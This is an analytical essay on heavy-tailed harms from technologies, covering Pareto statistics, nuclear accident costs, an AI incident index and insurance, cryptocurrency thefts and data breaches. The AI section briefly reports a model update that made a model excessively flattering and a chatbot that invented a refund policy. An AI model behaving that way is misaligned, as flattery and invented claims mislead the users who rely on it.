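Most technologies have some harms on record, but the average of those harms may not be close to the true average. For 1,000 harms drawn from a Pareto distribution, a typical worst harm is the size that only one in 1,000 exceeds. If α is 1.1, the formula for the worst fraction shows that still larger harms make up 0.001^(1 − 1/1.1), or about 53%, of the true average.

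A record without any of those larger harms would average about 5m, while the true average is 11m. More data helps slowly. With a million harms, about 28% of the true average still comes from harms larger than the typical worst case. If α is 1.5, the problem is much milder, and only 10% comes from harms larger than the typical worst of 1,000.

If many people each collected 1,000 harms, most would get an average that was too low, and a few would get one that was far too high. With an α of 1.1 and a large sample, about 91% of observed averages fall below the true mean. They are still unbiased in the usual sense, because the average of everyone's averages would tend towards the true value. The record of a technology that has just had its worst disaster can therefore make it look more dangerous than it is.

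Taleb calculates that estimating the average of an 80/20 Pareto distribution takes 10^11 (a hundred billion) observations to reduce the error as much as 30 observations do for a bell curve. He adds that 92% of observations in such a distribution are smaller than the true mean, so even an accurate description of the typical harm is a poor guide to the average.

He recommends estimating α first and then calculating the average from it. If there are n harms above m, the best-fitting α is n divided by the sum of ln(x/m) over those harms, where x is the size of each harm. Moderate harms provide useful information about α, so its estimate settles much faster than the average does.

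This is an improvement, but Taleb's presentation makes its limits easy to underrate. The standard error of the estimate is about α/√n, which is 0.11 for 100 harms and an α of 1.1. If the true α is one standard error higher, the average harm is about 6m, and if it is one standard error lower, the average is infinite. With 10,000 harms the same range narrows to between 10m and 12m, but few technologies have had 10,000 serious accidents, and one that had would hardly have a good record. The method also assumes that the Pareto formula holds for harms larger than any in the data.

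### What people learn from experience

Ordinary users form an impression of a technology by trying it and noticing what happens, not by calculating averages or upper bounds. Psychologists have studied a simple version of this by comparing people who read about a gamble with people who learn about it by trying it.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students at the Technion in Israel chose between pairs of gambles. Each student faced three of six problems. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each click on a button showed one outcome drawn from the gamble behind it, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for real money, at 2 cents a point.

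One problem resembles a technology with rare harms. The students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the description, 64% preferred the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned from the buttons. Across the six problems, the proportion choosing the better option differed between the two groups by an average of 36 percentage points.

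The students who used the buttons stopped early, after a median of 15 clicks per problem, or about seven per button. In seven clicks, a person has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten. Averaged across the problems, 78% of these students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. When the rare outcome was a good one, 23% of those who had seen it too rarely chose the gamble containing it, compared with 58% of the others.

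Hertwig and his co-authors concluded that people act as if they give rare events less weight when they learn about them from experience, and they called for a separate theory of such decisions. According to prospect theory, the leading theory at the time, people give small probabilities too much weight. But the evidence for it came mainly from studies in which people read the probabilities.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, obtained the original data and argued that no new theory was needed. Prospect theory predicted most of the choices when they applied it to the frequencies each student had seen. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben Gurion University and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched what the students had observed, with a median correlation of 0.97. On this account, the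 students remembered and judged their samples well, but the samples were too small. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that sampling error does not explain the whole effect.

The dispute matters less for judging technologies than it might seem to. If Fox and Hadar are right, most attentive users with accurate memories will still underrate a rare harm because they have never experienced it. Training them to reason better would do little to correct this, but telling them about other people's accidents would help.

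These experiments are limited evidence about technology. The rarest event had a probability of 2.5%, the largest loss was 64 cents, and none of the gambles had a heavy tail. People also learn about plane crashes from the news, which is closer to reading a description than to experience, and they may then give crashes too much weight. Experience is most likely to mislead when a harm is rare, unfamiliar and little reported. Almost no one, however attentive, will encounter a harm that occurs once in a million uses.

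### How to recognise a Pareto tail

The calculations so far have mostly assumed a Pareto distribution with a known α, but in practice researchers have to infer both the form of the distribution and α from data. For a Pareto distribution, plotting the chance of exceeding x against x on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with a slope of −α. Researchers have therefore often plotted their data this way, seen a roughly straight line and concluded that the data follow a power law.

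A power law produces a straight line on a log-log plot, but distributions with very different tails can appear to do so too, so the line is weak evidence of a power law. Clauset and his co-authors drew artificial samples of 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal distribution and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight.

Measuring the slope by eye or with an ordinary regression is also risky, because such fits "can be grossly erroneous", as *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* warns. When Clauset and colleagues fitted straight lines to histograms of 10,000 values they had generated with a tail index of 1.5, they got estimates between about 0.2 and 0.5. An analyst who trusted those estimates would have reported an infinite mean, when the true mean was three times the minimum value.

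Clauset and his co-authors propose a procedure in three steps:

1. Estimate where the power-law tail begins, by choosing the starting point that leaves the smallest gap between the data and the fitted curve. Estimate how steep the tail is by maximum likelihood, which finds the α that makes the observed data most probable.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to each and measure the gap between data and curve. If no more than one in ten of the artificial sets has a larger gap than the real data, reject the power law.
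3. Compare how probable the data are under the power law and under alternatives such as the lognormal, and check whether the difference is too large to be chance.

They applied this to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen passed the second step. The seven that failed included Californian earthquakes, American wildfires and the fortunes of the 400 richest Americans, even though the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had developed his formula to describe wealth. Those that passed included wars, deaths in terrorist attacks and the number of customers affected by American blackouts.

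Passing the test is weak evidence for a power law when there are few data points. In trials with artificial data, samples of 100 or fewer were too small to rule out a power law even when the values came from another distribution. The fitted tails for wars and blackouts were below that limit, with 70 wars and 59 blackouts. The third step was often inconclusive. Clauset and his co-authors reported that they could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24 data sets, the sizes of files downloaded from the web.

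Even when the fit is good, α can change. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), people who took Pareto's law of wealth to be fixed inferred that attempts to change the distribution were pointless. Inferring from past accidents that safety rules cannot lighten the tail would be the same mistake. For example, a rule that limits how many people live near a chemical plant directly reduces the size of the largest possible accident.

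### If the tail is lognormal

If harms are lognormal, their average is always finite and lacks the extreme dependence on an upper limit that comes with an α below 1. The average harm above a threshold is also a multiple of the threshold that shrinks towards 1 as the threshold rises, rather than a fixed multiple.

The single big jump still occurs when harms are lognormal, because that distribution is heavy-tailed. The 3/n bound also holds, since it doesn't depend on the sizes of harms. How concentrated the harm is depends on the spread, σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the harm. The worst 1% of harms supply about 9% of the total when σ is 1, 37% when it is 2 and 75% when it is 3. For the same values of σ, about 2%, 14% and 46% of the true average lies beyond the typical worst of 1,000 harms. Taleb warns against treating a lognormal fit as reassuring, because the distribution behaves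 like a thin-tailed one when σ is small and like a very thick-tailed one when σ is large. With a σ of 3, it is nearly as troublesome as a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.1.

The choice between a Pareto and a lognormal distribution matters most for harms larger than any in the data. A Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5 and a smallest harm of $1 million puts one harm in ten above $4.6 million and one in a thousand above $100 million. A lognormal distribution can match it at both points, and the two curves are close between them. Out of 1,000 harms, the Pareto distribution predicts that ten will exceed $21.5 million and the lognormal predicts about 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. For harms above $10 billion, the Pareto distribution gives one in a million and the lognormal about one in 300 million. A few thousand more harms would probably not include one that large under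 either distribution, so waiting for such events would not settle which curve is right.

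## Nuclear power and AI services: rarer incidents, larger worst cases

A technology's share of good uses can rise while its worst accidents get worse. Its makers may prevent most ordinary failures but not the rare large ones, or people may start to use it where a failure does more harm. Nuclear power's record is long enough to check for this pattern. AI services may be following it too, though there is much less evidence.

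### The nuclear accident record

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 accidents at nuclear energy facilities between 1946 and 2014. It draws on published reports of unintended events that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of property damage, and it covers mines, fuel plants and transport as well as reactors. The cost of each accident includes destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, in 2013 dollars, plus $6 million for each death, the low end of the values US agencies place on a life.

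Because small accidents often go unreported, their main analysis covers only accidents that cost at least $20 million. The rate on their fitted curve was about 1.6 such accidents per 100 reactor-years in 1970, and they estimate 0.2 to 0.3 for 2014. If each year of running a reactor counts as one use, the share of uses without such an accident rose from roughly 98.4% to between 99.7% and 99.8%. The rate dropped sharply after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and has been roughly flat since.

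Accident sizes changed around 1980, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The last three rows of this table come from the paper's list of the 15 costliest accidents.

| | Before 1980 | From 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents costing at least $20 million | 44 | 59 |
| Median cost of these | $283 million | $77 million |
| Accidents costing at least $1.33 billion | 11 | 4 |
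| Combined cost of those | $33 billion | $216 billion |
| Costliest accident | $8 billion (Rocky Flats) | $166 billion (Fukushima) |

Wheatley and colleagues report that the median damage per accident was about 3.5 times smaller after the change. But damage from the later accidents fits a Pareto tail with an α of about 0.55, low enough that the distribution's mean is infinite, whereas the tail for the earlier accidents falls off exponentially. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents.

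The heavier tail in the table comes from just three accidents, at Fukushima, Chernobyl ($32 billion) and Tsuruga, Japan, in 1995 ($15.5 billion). Billion-dollar accidents became rarer, as did smaller ones. A statistical test finds that the two periods differ (p = 0.015), but it compares whole distributions and is most sensitive near the middle, so it is better evidence that typical losses fell than that the tail grew heavier.

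The result also depends on which accidents are counted. Some of the costliest early ones happened at Rocky Flats and Kyshtym, which made material for nuclear weapons. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, built a better database of about 900 events. They called it "improper and misleading" to count weapons and experimental sites among core-damage accidents at commercial plants. Leaving those sites out of the earlier data would probably make the fall in the median look smaller.

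The costs are also uncertain. A later news article from the University of Sussex puts the combined cost of Chernobyl and Fukushima at $425 billion, five times that of all the other accidents together. If Fukushima's cost is still $166 billion, Chernobyl's is about $259 billion, eight times the earlier figure. Fukushima's share of the total then falls from 60% to about a third. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) uses an enlarged set of 216 events, in which the two disasters make up 84% of the damage.

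The finding that a few accidents dominate the total still holds after these revisions. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) re-analysed the costs of the 216 events and estimated α at between 0.40 and 0.78. All of these estimates imply an infinite mean.

### How the largest possible accident sets the average

Since no accident can cost an infinite amount, Wheatley and colleagues calculate the expected damage with three different limits on the worst case. About one accident a year worldwide costs at least $20 million, so the average cost of these accidents is roughly the expected damage per year.

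| Largest possible accident | One Pareto tail (α = 0.55) | Heavier tail (α = 0.4) above $1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| As costly as Fukushima | $1.4 billion a year | $1.5 billion a year |
| 10 times as costly | $4.0 billion a year | $5.4 billion a year |
| 100 times as costly | $11.3 billion a year | $20.5 billion a year |

(The preprint prints these two sets of figures under each other's labels, as its own formula shows.)

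The highest limit, nearly $17 trillion, is more plausible than it sounds. Wheatley and his co-authors point out that New York and Zurich both lie close to a working reactor, and that losing such a city could cost tens of trillions of dollars. The lowest limit is probably too low, because it assumes that the worst accident so far is also the worst possible. Damage from the three costliest accidents since 1980 averages about $6 billion a year over 35 years, four times the figure in the first row. Bad luck may explain part of that gap, since the fitted curves predict an accident as costly as Fukushima only once in 75 to 185 years.

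The right-hand column reflects the idea that the largest accidents are "dragon kings", outliers produced by runaway failures that don't occur in smaller accidents. The evidence for this is stronger for radiation than for cost. Four radiation releases were much larger than the rest, but the tests on costs gave p-values of around 0.1, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, also found outliers among nuclear accidents, but warned that such tests depend heavily on the distribution assumed for the other accidents.

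### Engineers' estimates and the industry's reply

The nuclear industry usually estimates risk from a plant's design instead of from past accidents. In probabilistic safety assessment, engineers list the chains of events that could make a plant fail, give each step a probability and work out how often each chain should occur. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018, first published in 2013) compared such estimates with 99 recorded events. Losses above $1 billion had occurred about a hundred times as often as estimated.

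A simpler comparison gives a smaller gap between expected and actual accidents. Assessments of existing reactors put the chance of core damage at no more than about one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The industry had accumulated 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, so it should have had about one such accident. It had three or five, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one accident or three.

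Sornette and colleagues suggest that the estimates go wrong over how failures spread. In their model, an accident that has reached one level of severity goes on to the next with probability β, and each further level multiplies the added damage by Λ. The chance of reaching level n is then β^n, while the damage grows roughly as Λ^n. Eliminating n gives a Pareto tail with

α = −ln β / ln Λ

The engineers' curve corresponds to a β of 0.90 and a Λ of 1.05, which gives an α of about 2.2. The record corresponds to a β of 0.95 and a Λ of 1.10, which gives an α of about 0.5. Raising β and Λ by 0.05 each is enough to turn a tail with a stable average into one without a stable average.

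Wheatley and colleagues set out two replies from the industry's defenders. One is that most assessments cover only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant, so it is unfair to test them against every accident. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't help someone judging the whole technology, because a tsunami does the same damage whether or not the assessment included it.

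The other reply is that the industry learns from accidents, so old ones are poor evidence about present reactors. Three Mile Island led to full-scale control-room simulators, and Fukushima is leading to designs that can cool a reactor for long periods without mains power. The falling accident rate supports this. Wheatley and his co-authors answer that insurers price risks successfully in other industries that learn, and that the reforms after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did not make the tail lighter. They concede it was too early to judge the reforms after Fukushima.

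Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl, but the proportion of large losses to small ones did not change significantly. They warn that their database is not reliable enough for policy recommendations. The second result conflicts with the later finding that the tail grew heavier. The safest reading of the two papers is that the industry became much better at preventing accidents, but there is no clear evidence that it became better at stopping them from growing.

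*Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, a later study of near-accidents, attributes 95% of the risk to external factors and calculates that designs focused on those factors could make Fukushima-scale accidents much rarer.

### Deaths and dollars per unit of electricity

This does not make nuclear power more harmful than its alternatives. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity, oil 18 and gas 2.8, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) also rates nuclear power's safety record as very good compared with other sources of electricity, based on immediate and delayed deaths from accidents that killed five or more people.

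An average of past deaths could miss the worst accident, just as an average of past costs could. But the gap between the death rates of nuclear power and fossil fuels is wide enough to allow for this. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so they would have had to cause about 2.5 million deaths to match coal's death rate, or 280,000 to match that of gas. The engineering studies that Sornette and colleagues cite put the worst case at about 100,000 eventual deaths, with a probability of one in 100 million per reactor-year or less. If the true probability is a hundred times as high, such accidents add an expected 0.1 deaths per reactor-year, or about 0.015 per terawatt-hour. That would raise nuclear power's death rate by half and leave it far below that of gas.

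A technology with heavy-tailed harms can therefore still merit a favourable verdict. A heavy tail makes the harm uneven and its average uncertain, but the verdict depends on how large that average could plausibly be and on what people would use instead. Wheatley and colleagues say in their 2016 paper that they did not assess the risks of shutting reactors down, such as those from burning more fossil fuel.

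Nuclear power looks worse when its harm is measured in money rather than deaths, because its accidents cause far more property damage than loss of life. According to the 2016 paper, the Fukushima evacuation caused at least 573 immediate deaths. Valued at $6 million each, those deaths account for $3.4 billion, about 2% of the accident's $166 billion total. Evacuating a region protects people from radiation but adds to the property losses, because they have to abandon their homes and businesses. Coal does most of its damage by gradually shortening lives, and a database of accidents doesn't include those deaths.

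Applying the same $6 million per death to fossil fuels allows a rough comparison. Deaths from coal cost about $150 million per terawatt-hour, and deaths from gas about $17 million. For nuclear power, even the highest figure in the table of limits, $20.5 billion a year, is only about $8 million per terawatt-hour, because reactors generate around 2,500 terawatt-hours a year. Nuclear power would keep its advantage over coal under almost any plausible change to the tail. Its advantage over gas is only about two to one, so a higher limit or the revised cost of Chernobyl could remove it. These sums leave out climate change, which would raise the cost of both coal and gas.

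### The AI incident index

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report on insurance, describes a similar divergence for AI. It focuses on AI agents, which are systems built on language models that can plan and act with little human supervision, but its figures cover advanced AI services in general. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year, to nearly four times their 2023 level, while usage grew by about 350% a year, to 19 times its 2023 level. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%.

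The incident index averages four series, each relative to its 2023 level where data exist:

- incidents in a public database that relies on news reports and voluntary submissions
- OpenAI's reports of complaints, content removals and child-safety referrals
- Anthropic's reports of banned accounts and child-safety referrals
- lawsuits over generative AI

The usage index combines numbers of users, messages, the amount of text processed and business spending, which counts double.

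The paper describes its data as too noisy, and covering too short a period, for strong conclusions. There are only three yearly data points, and some series have no figures for 2023. The incident index mixes real harms with attempts that companies blocked and with unproven court claims. Companies that look harder for misuse also report more of it, which would make the decline look too small. The paper also suggests that the public database may be missing a growing number of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the decline look too large.

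They tested the result by leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose when they dropped both the public database and the lawsuits, and they attribute that rise mainly to missing data. The exception matters more than they acknowledge, because without those two series only the companies' own reports remain.

The report's one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement than the 80% fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation measure grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the measure fell by about 12% per message. The report's usage index also includes the amount of text processed, which newer models inflate by generating long chains of reasoning. Some of the 80% fall may therefore come from how the report measures usage.

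Even if the fall in incidents per use is real, AI may not be doing less harm per use. The index counts a false refund promise and a death as one incident each, and a rise of about fivefold in the average harm per incident would cancel the fall. Trout and colleagues state that the ratio shows neither the absolute level of risk nor the distribution of losses.

The report cites a series of cases as evidence that the worst losses are growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, saying it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Families have since filed wrongful-death suits, each of which could settle for millions or tens of millions, according to the report. The report also cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that can find and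 exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

These cases show that larger losses have become possible, but they don't provide a measured tail like the one for nuclear accidents. More incidents also tend to produce a larger worst case, even if the tail is unchanged. With a Pareto tail and an α of 1.5, four times as many incidents would typically include a worst one about 2.5 times as large. The jump from a refund to a lawsuit over tens of millions is far bigger than that, but these examples were chosen to illustrate a trend, and the amount claimed in a lawsuit is not a proven loss.

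The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also did the index analysis. Both findings suit a company in the AI insurance business, because falling incident rates suggest that AI is insurable and rising worst cases suggest that it needs insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) had already proposed requiring leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes. The more than 30 other authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to the report, they do not necessarily endorse every claim.

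### Why shared failures defeat pooling

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of the deployments the report considers. A defect in one model could therefore harm thousands of businesses at once. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering, and withdrew the update a week later.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 per customer. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about 100 claims in a typical year and very rarely more than 130, so charging each customer $13,000 covers the claims in nearly every year.

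Now suppose that all the customers rely on the same model, which fails once in a hundred years and harms all of them. Each customer still has a 1% chance of a loss each year, and 99% of customer-years still pass without one. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion, or $1 million per customer, in the year the model fails. Doubling the number of customers would double that payout, so pooling does not reduce the risk.

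Most real cases lie between these two. If n customers' losses have the same variance σ² and each pair has a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average loss = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term shrinks as the insurer adds customers, but the first does not. In the example, a correlation of only 0.1 keeps the standard deviation of the average loss above $31,000 per customer, three times the expected loss, no matter how many customers join.

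Correlation between customers' losses can therefore make an insurer's total losses heavy-tailed even when no single customer can lose much. Pooling can then fail without the enormous single claims that make other heavy-tailed losses hard to insure.

Trout and colleagues give several reasons why a shared failure might do less damage than this. Each provider runs several models that fail in different ways, most developers keep a rival's model as a backup, and companies can often fix flaws quickly. The failures they describe had not yet caused a major loss across many businesses. Their closest comparison is the 2024 outage that followed a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike. They estimate that the outage cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

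Insurers currently refuse to cover large outages at the model providers and limit policies to tens of millions of dollars. The report predicts that private insurers will offer almost no cover for catastrophes above about $50 billion, leaving most of that cost to governments. It cites nuclear insurance as grounds for optimism, saying that insurers rated nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s. But nuclear insurers also cap their payouts, so their accuracy is evidence only about losses below the cap, and most of the cost of an accident like Fukushima is above it.

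## Deliberate misuse: theft, data breaches and terrorism

Accidents happen more or less at random, but thieves look for the most valuable account they can get into, and terrorists look for crowds. An average over past uses can describe accidents, but the harm from an attack depends on the best opportunities still open to the attacker. Past harm is also a less reliable guide to future harm for attacks than for accidents, because attackers study defences and change their plans.

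### How choice raises the harm

The heavier the tail of the losses, the more an attacker gains by choosing the target. Suppose the possible losses of 1,000 targets follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5 and a minimum of m. An accident that hits one target at random does 3m of damage on average. An attacker who can rob only one target, and knows which is the richest, typically takes about 100m, or 33 times as much. If the losses followed an exponential distribution instead, the largest of the 1,000 would be only about seven times the average.

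Real attackers fall short of this because they seldom know which target is richest, rich targets tend to have good defences, and an attacker's gain can differ a great deal from the victim's loss. But attackers are still selective. In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Microsoft researchers Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact software flaws. North Korean hackers have been stealing more money in fewer incidents, according to Chainalysis research summarised in PYMNTS's *Crypto Thefts Reached $3.4 Billion in 2025*.

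### When defences keep the share low

If a fraction a of all uses are attempts at misuse and defences stop a fraction d of those attempts, the share of harmful uses is

q = a(1 − d)

Suppose one use in a thousand is an attempted fraud and the operator blocks 99.9% of them. Only one use in a million does harm, so the share of good uses is 99.9999%. If the operator concluded that the controls were unnecessary and removed them, the harmful share would rise a thousandfold even with no new fraudsters, and probably further as others learned that the controls were gone.

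The same q of one in a million would also result if only one use in a million were an attempted fraud and the controls stopped nothing. A low share of misuse therefore can't show whether the controls work. Counts of blocked attempts and comparisons between places with different controls help distinguish the two cases.

In November 2025, thieves stole from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading system that runs as software on a blockchain. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) reports that Balancer's operators could still pause some of the newer pools of money, and that doing so contained the loss. In older pools, the power to pause had expired by design, and the theft succeeded. Elem and Talmon recommend letting such powers lapse only after the software has met explicit security standards, rather than on a fixed date.

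Unlike a tsunami, an attacker can look for gaps in the defenses. In the same episode, another company, Sonic Labs, froze the suspected thief's accounts within two hours, but the thief found a way around the freeze and 78.5% of the funds disappeared. Attackers can also move on to a less well defended target, in which case one company's record improves by more than public safety does.

### One event among many uses

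If each of N uses independently has a probability p of ending in a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to 1 − e^(−pN) when p is small. If p is one in a billion and people use the technology a billion times, this comes to 63%, although 99.9999999% of uses can be expected to end well. The probability reaches 50% after about 693 million uses and 95% after three billion. A service with 800 million users a week passes a billion user-weeks in under nine days.

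The formula assumes that every use carries the same independent risk, which is doubtful for misuse. If the same fifty people have the will and the skill to do great harm, doubling the number of honest uses halves p, the risk per use, but doesn't change the total risk. N should then be the number of attempts by capable attackers, which grows only if the technology reaches more people with bad intentions or makes the harm easier to do.

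Attacks can also share a cause. Suppose a product has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a hidden weakness, and if it does, a thousand of its billion uses will be attacks on that weakness. The average risk per use is still one in a billion, and the expected number of attacks is still one. But there is now a 0.1% chance of a thousand attacks and a 99.9% chance of none. If attacks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 63%.

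People with good intentions may also cause a catastrophe. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the step's value, with some error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. The step therefore happens whenever the most optimistic member favours it.

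For example, suppose the step's true value is −1, each person's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and each person goes ahead if their estimate is above zero. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With ten people, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%. Reducing that to 16% would require each of the ten to go ahead only if their estimate exceeded about 1.1.

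This result depends on several assumptions. One person must be able to take the step alone, and the others must be unable to prevent or undo it. The errors must be at least partly independent, because ten people who make the same mistake are no more dangerous than one. Each person must also ignore what the others' restraint implies. Someone who notices that nine equally well-informed colleagues have held back has a reason to doubt their own estimate. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend acting on such reasons by consulting the others or deferring to the group.

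Having more actors also makes good steps more likely. If the true value in the example were +1, one person would act 84% of the time, and at least one person in a group of ten would almost always act. The curse is therefore a serious problem mainly when acting wrongly does more harm than wrongly holding back. When any one person can veto a step, the problem is reversed, and good steps happen too rarely.

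### Cryptocurrency thefts

Cryptocurrency thefts are unusually easy to measure because the ledgers are public. TRM Labs counts $2.87 billion stolen in nearly 150 hacks in 2025. One theft, from the exchange Bybit, accounted for $1.46 billion (51%), while the others averaged less than $10 million. Chainalysis puts the total higher, at $3.4 billion, and Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*, reports that North Korea took roughly 59% of it. By Chainalysis's count, the three largest thefts made up 69% of the losses, and for the first time the largest was more than 1,000 times the median, as PYMNTS reports.

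In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was more than twice TRM Labs' total for thefts in all of 2025. Binance shut down for several days and replaced the stolen coins from its reserves (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). In one tally of 45 thefts that month, the other 44 added up to only about $170 million (EconoTimes, 2026, *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate*).

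The number of thefts was a poor guide to the losses. A second October tally listed 56 incidents and $6.48 billion in losses. In November, the security firm PeckShield counted 64 hacks but only $268.8 million in losses, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026). That was more hacks than in either October tally, with losses about 96% lower. One French bank accounted for $133 million, about half of the November total.

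The $6.3 billion Binance theft would barely have shown up in a share of volume, because it was 0.05% of the roughly $13 trillion of attributed volume in 2025.

The average theft is hardly more informative, because one very large theft can raise it enough to look like a steady move to bigger targets. According to Chainalysis figures in Greig's article, North Korea was responsible for almost 90% of the hacking losses in 2026, and the average reported loss per attack was $185 million, up from $50 million in 2021. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026) reports that the security firm CertiK put all losses for the year at about $9.2 billion by the end of October. If North Korea took 90% of that at an average of $185 million, it carried out about 45 attacks, and those other than the Binance theft averaged about $45 million. This rough calculation, which mixes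 two firms' data, suggests that one theft could account for the whole increase.

The sums stolen are also an imperfect measure of the harm done. CertiK reports that $3.03 billion of October's losses was frozen or returned. Theft transfers money rather than destroying it, so society normally loses less than the sum stolen. In this case it could lose more, because North Korea uses stolen money to fund its weapons of mass destruction, as the former FBI deputy director Cynthia Kaiser wrote on LinkedIn.

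### A power law that fails its own test

Elem and Talmon collected 705 cryptocurrency failures from 2016 to 2026. They focused on 601 technical exploits, in which someone took advantage of a software fault and an emergency measure could in principle have helped. These exploits cost $9.6 billion, and fewer than 50 of them caused about 80% of the losses.

They conclude that the losses follow a power law with an α of about 1.33. They checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, where the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve was 0.150, and they took the p-value of less than 0.001 as confirmation. But a p-value that low normally counts against the fit, because samples drawn from the fitted curve would almost never show so large a gap. With 601 values, a gap of about 0.08 is enough to give a p-value of 0.001. Unless the reported result comes from a different test than the one named,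 it rejects a simple power law.

Elem and Talmon also don't state which exponent they mean. Some researchers report the exponent of the density curve, which is one higher than the tail index, so 1.33 could mean a tail index of 0.33. In that case, we would expect the largest theft to make up about two-thirds of the total or more. The largest theft the paper describes took $625 million, less than 7% of the total, so 1.33 is probably the tail index. But under a Pareto distribution with that index, the worst 50 of 601 losses would make up about 54% of the total, not 80%. The difference could arise if only losses above a certain size follow a Pareto distribution.

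The concentration of losses doesn't depend on any of this, because it comes from adding up the data. It is even greater in the full set of 705 cases. Ten of them, including the collapses of the cryptocurrency Terra and the exchange FTX, cost $61.8 billion, or 78% of all the losses. Elem and Talmon left these ten out because no emergency pause could have prevented them. That makes sense for a study of emergency pauses, but an assessment of cryptocurrency as a whole would miss most of the losses without them.

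### Data breaches

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2018; first published in 2010) covers 956 losses of personal data, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and 2008. It measures each loss by the number of identities exposed, such as credit card or social security numbers. The largest, at the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million. Above about 70,000 identities, the losses fit a Pareto tail with an index of 0.7 ± 0.1, and a more flexible curve did not fit significantly better.

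The number of breaches rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of their sizes stayed the same. It was also similar for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions, which have different security rules and hold different data. Maillart and Sornette suggest that organisations facing greater threats have built defences that just offset those threats. If so, a low share of breaches at a bank reflects the bank's spending on security as much as thieves' interest in banks.

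The largest losses of identities grew with an organisation's number of employees to the power 1.3, so an organisation ten times as large could lose about 20 times as many. Maillart and Sornette infer that once thieves are inside an organisation, taking many identities is hardly more work than taking a few.

With an index this low, if breaches continue at a constant rate, the total after two years is typically about 2.7 times the total after one. This growth would occur even if every breach came from the same distribution, so Maillart and Sornette go too far when they infer that privacy is necessarily becoming less secure.

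The harm from a breach may not be proportional to the number of identities stolen, and this affects the tail. If the cost of a breach grows as the number of identities to the power g, the tail index for cost is 0.7/g. If each identity costs the same, g is 1, the index stays at 0.7, and the average cost is infinite without an upper limit. But if a breach ten times as large costs less than five times as much, g is below 0.7 and the average is finite. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, cite research showing that the loss per record falls as breaches get larger. The data on small breaches are also incomplete, because most thefts from home computers are never recorded in a database.

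### Cyber catastrophes

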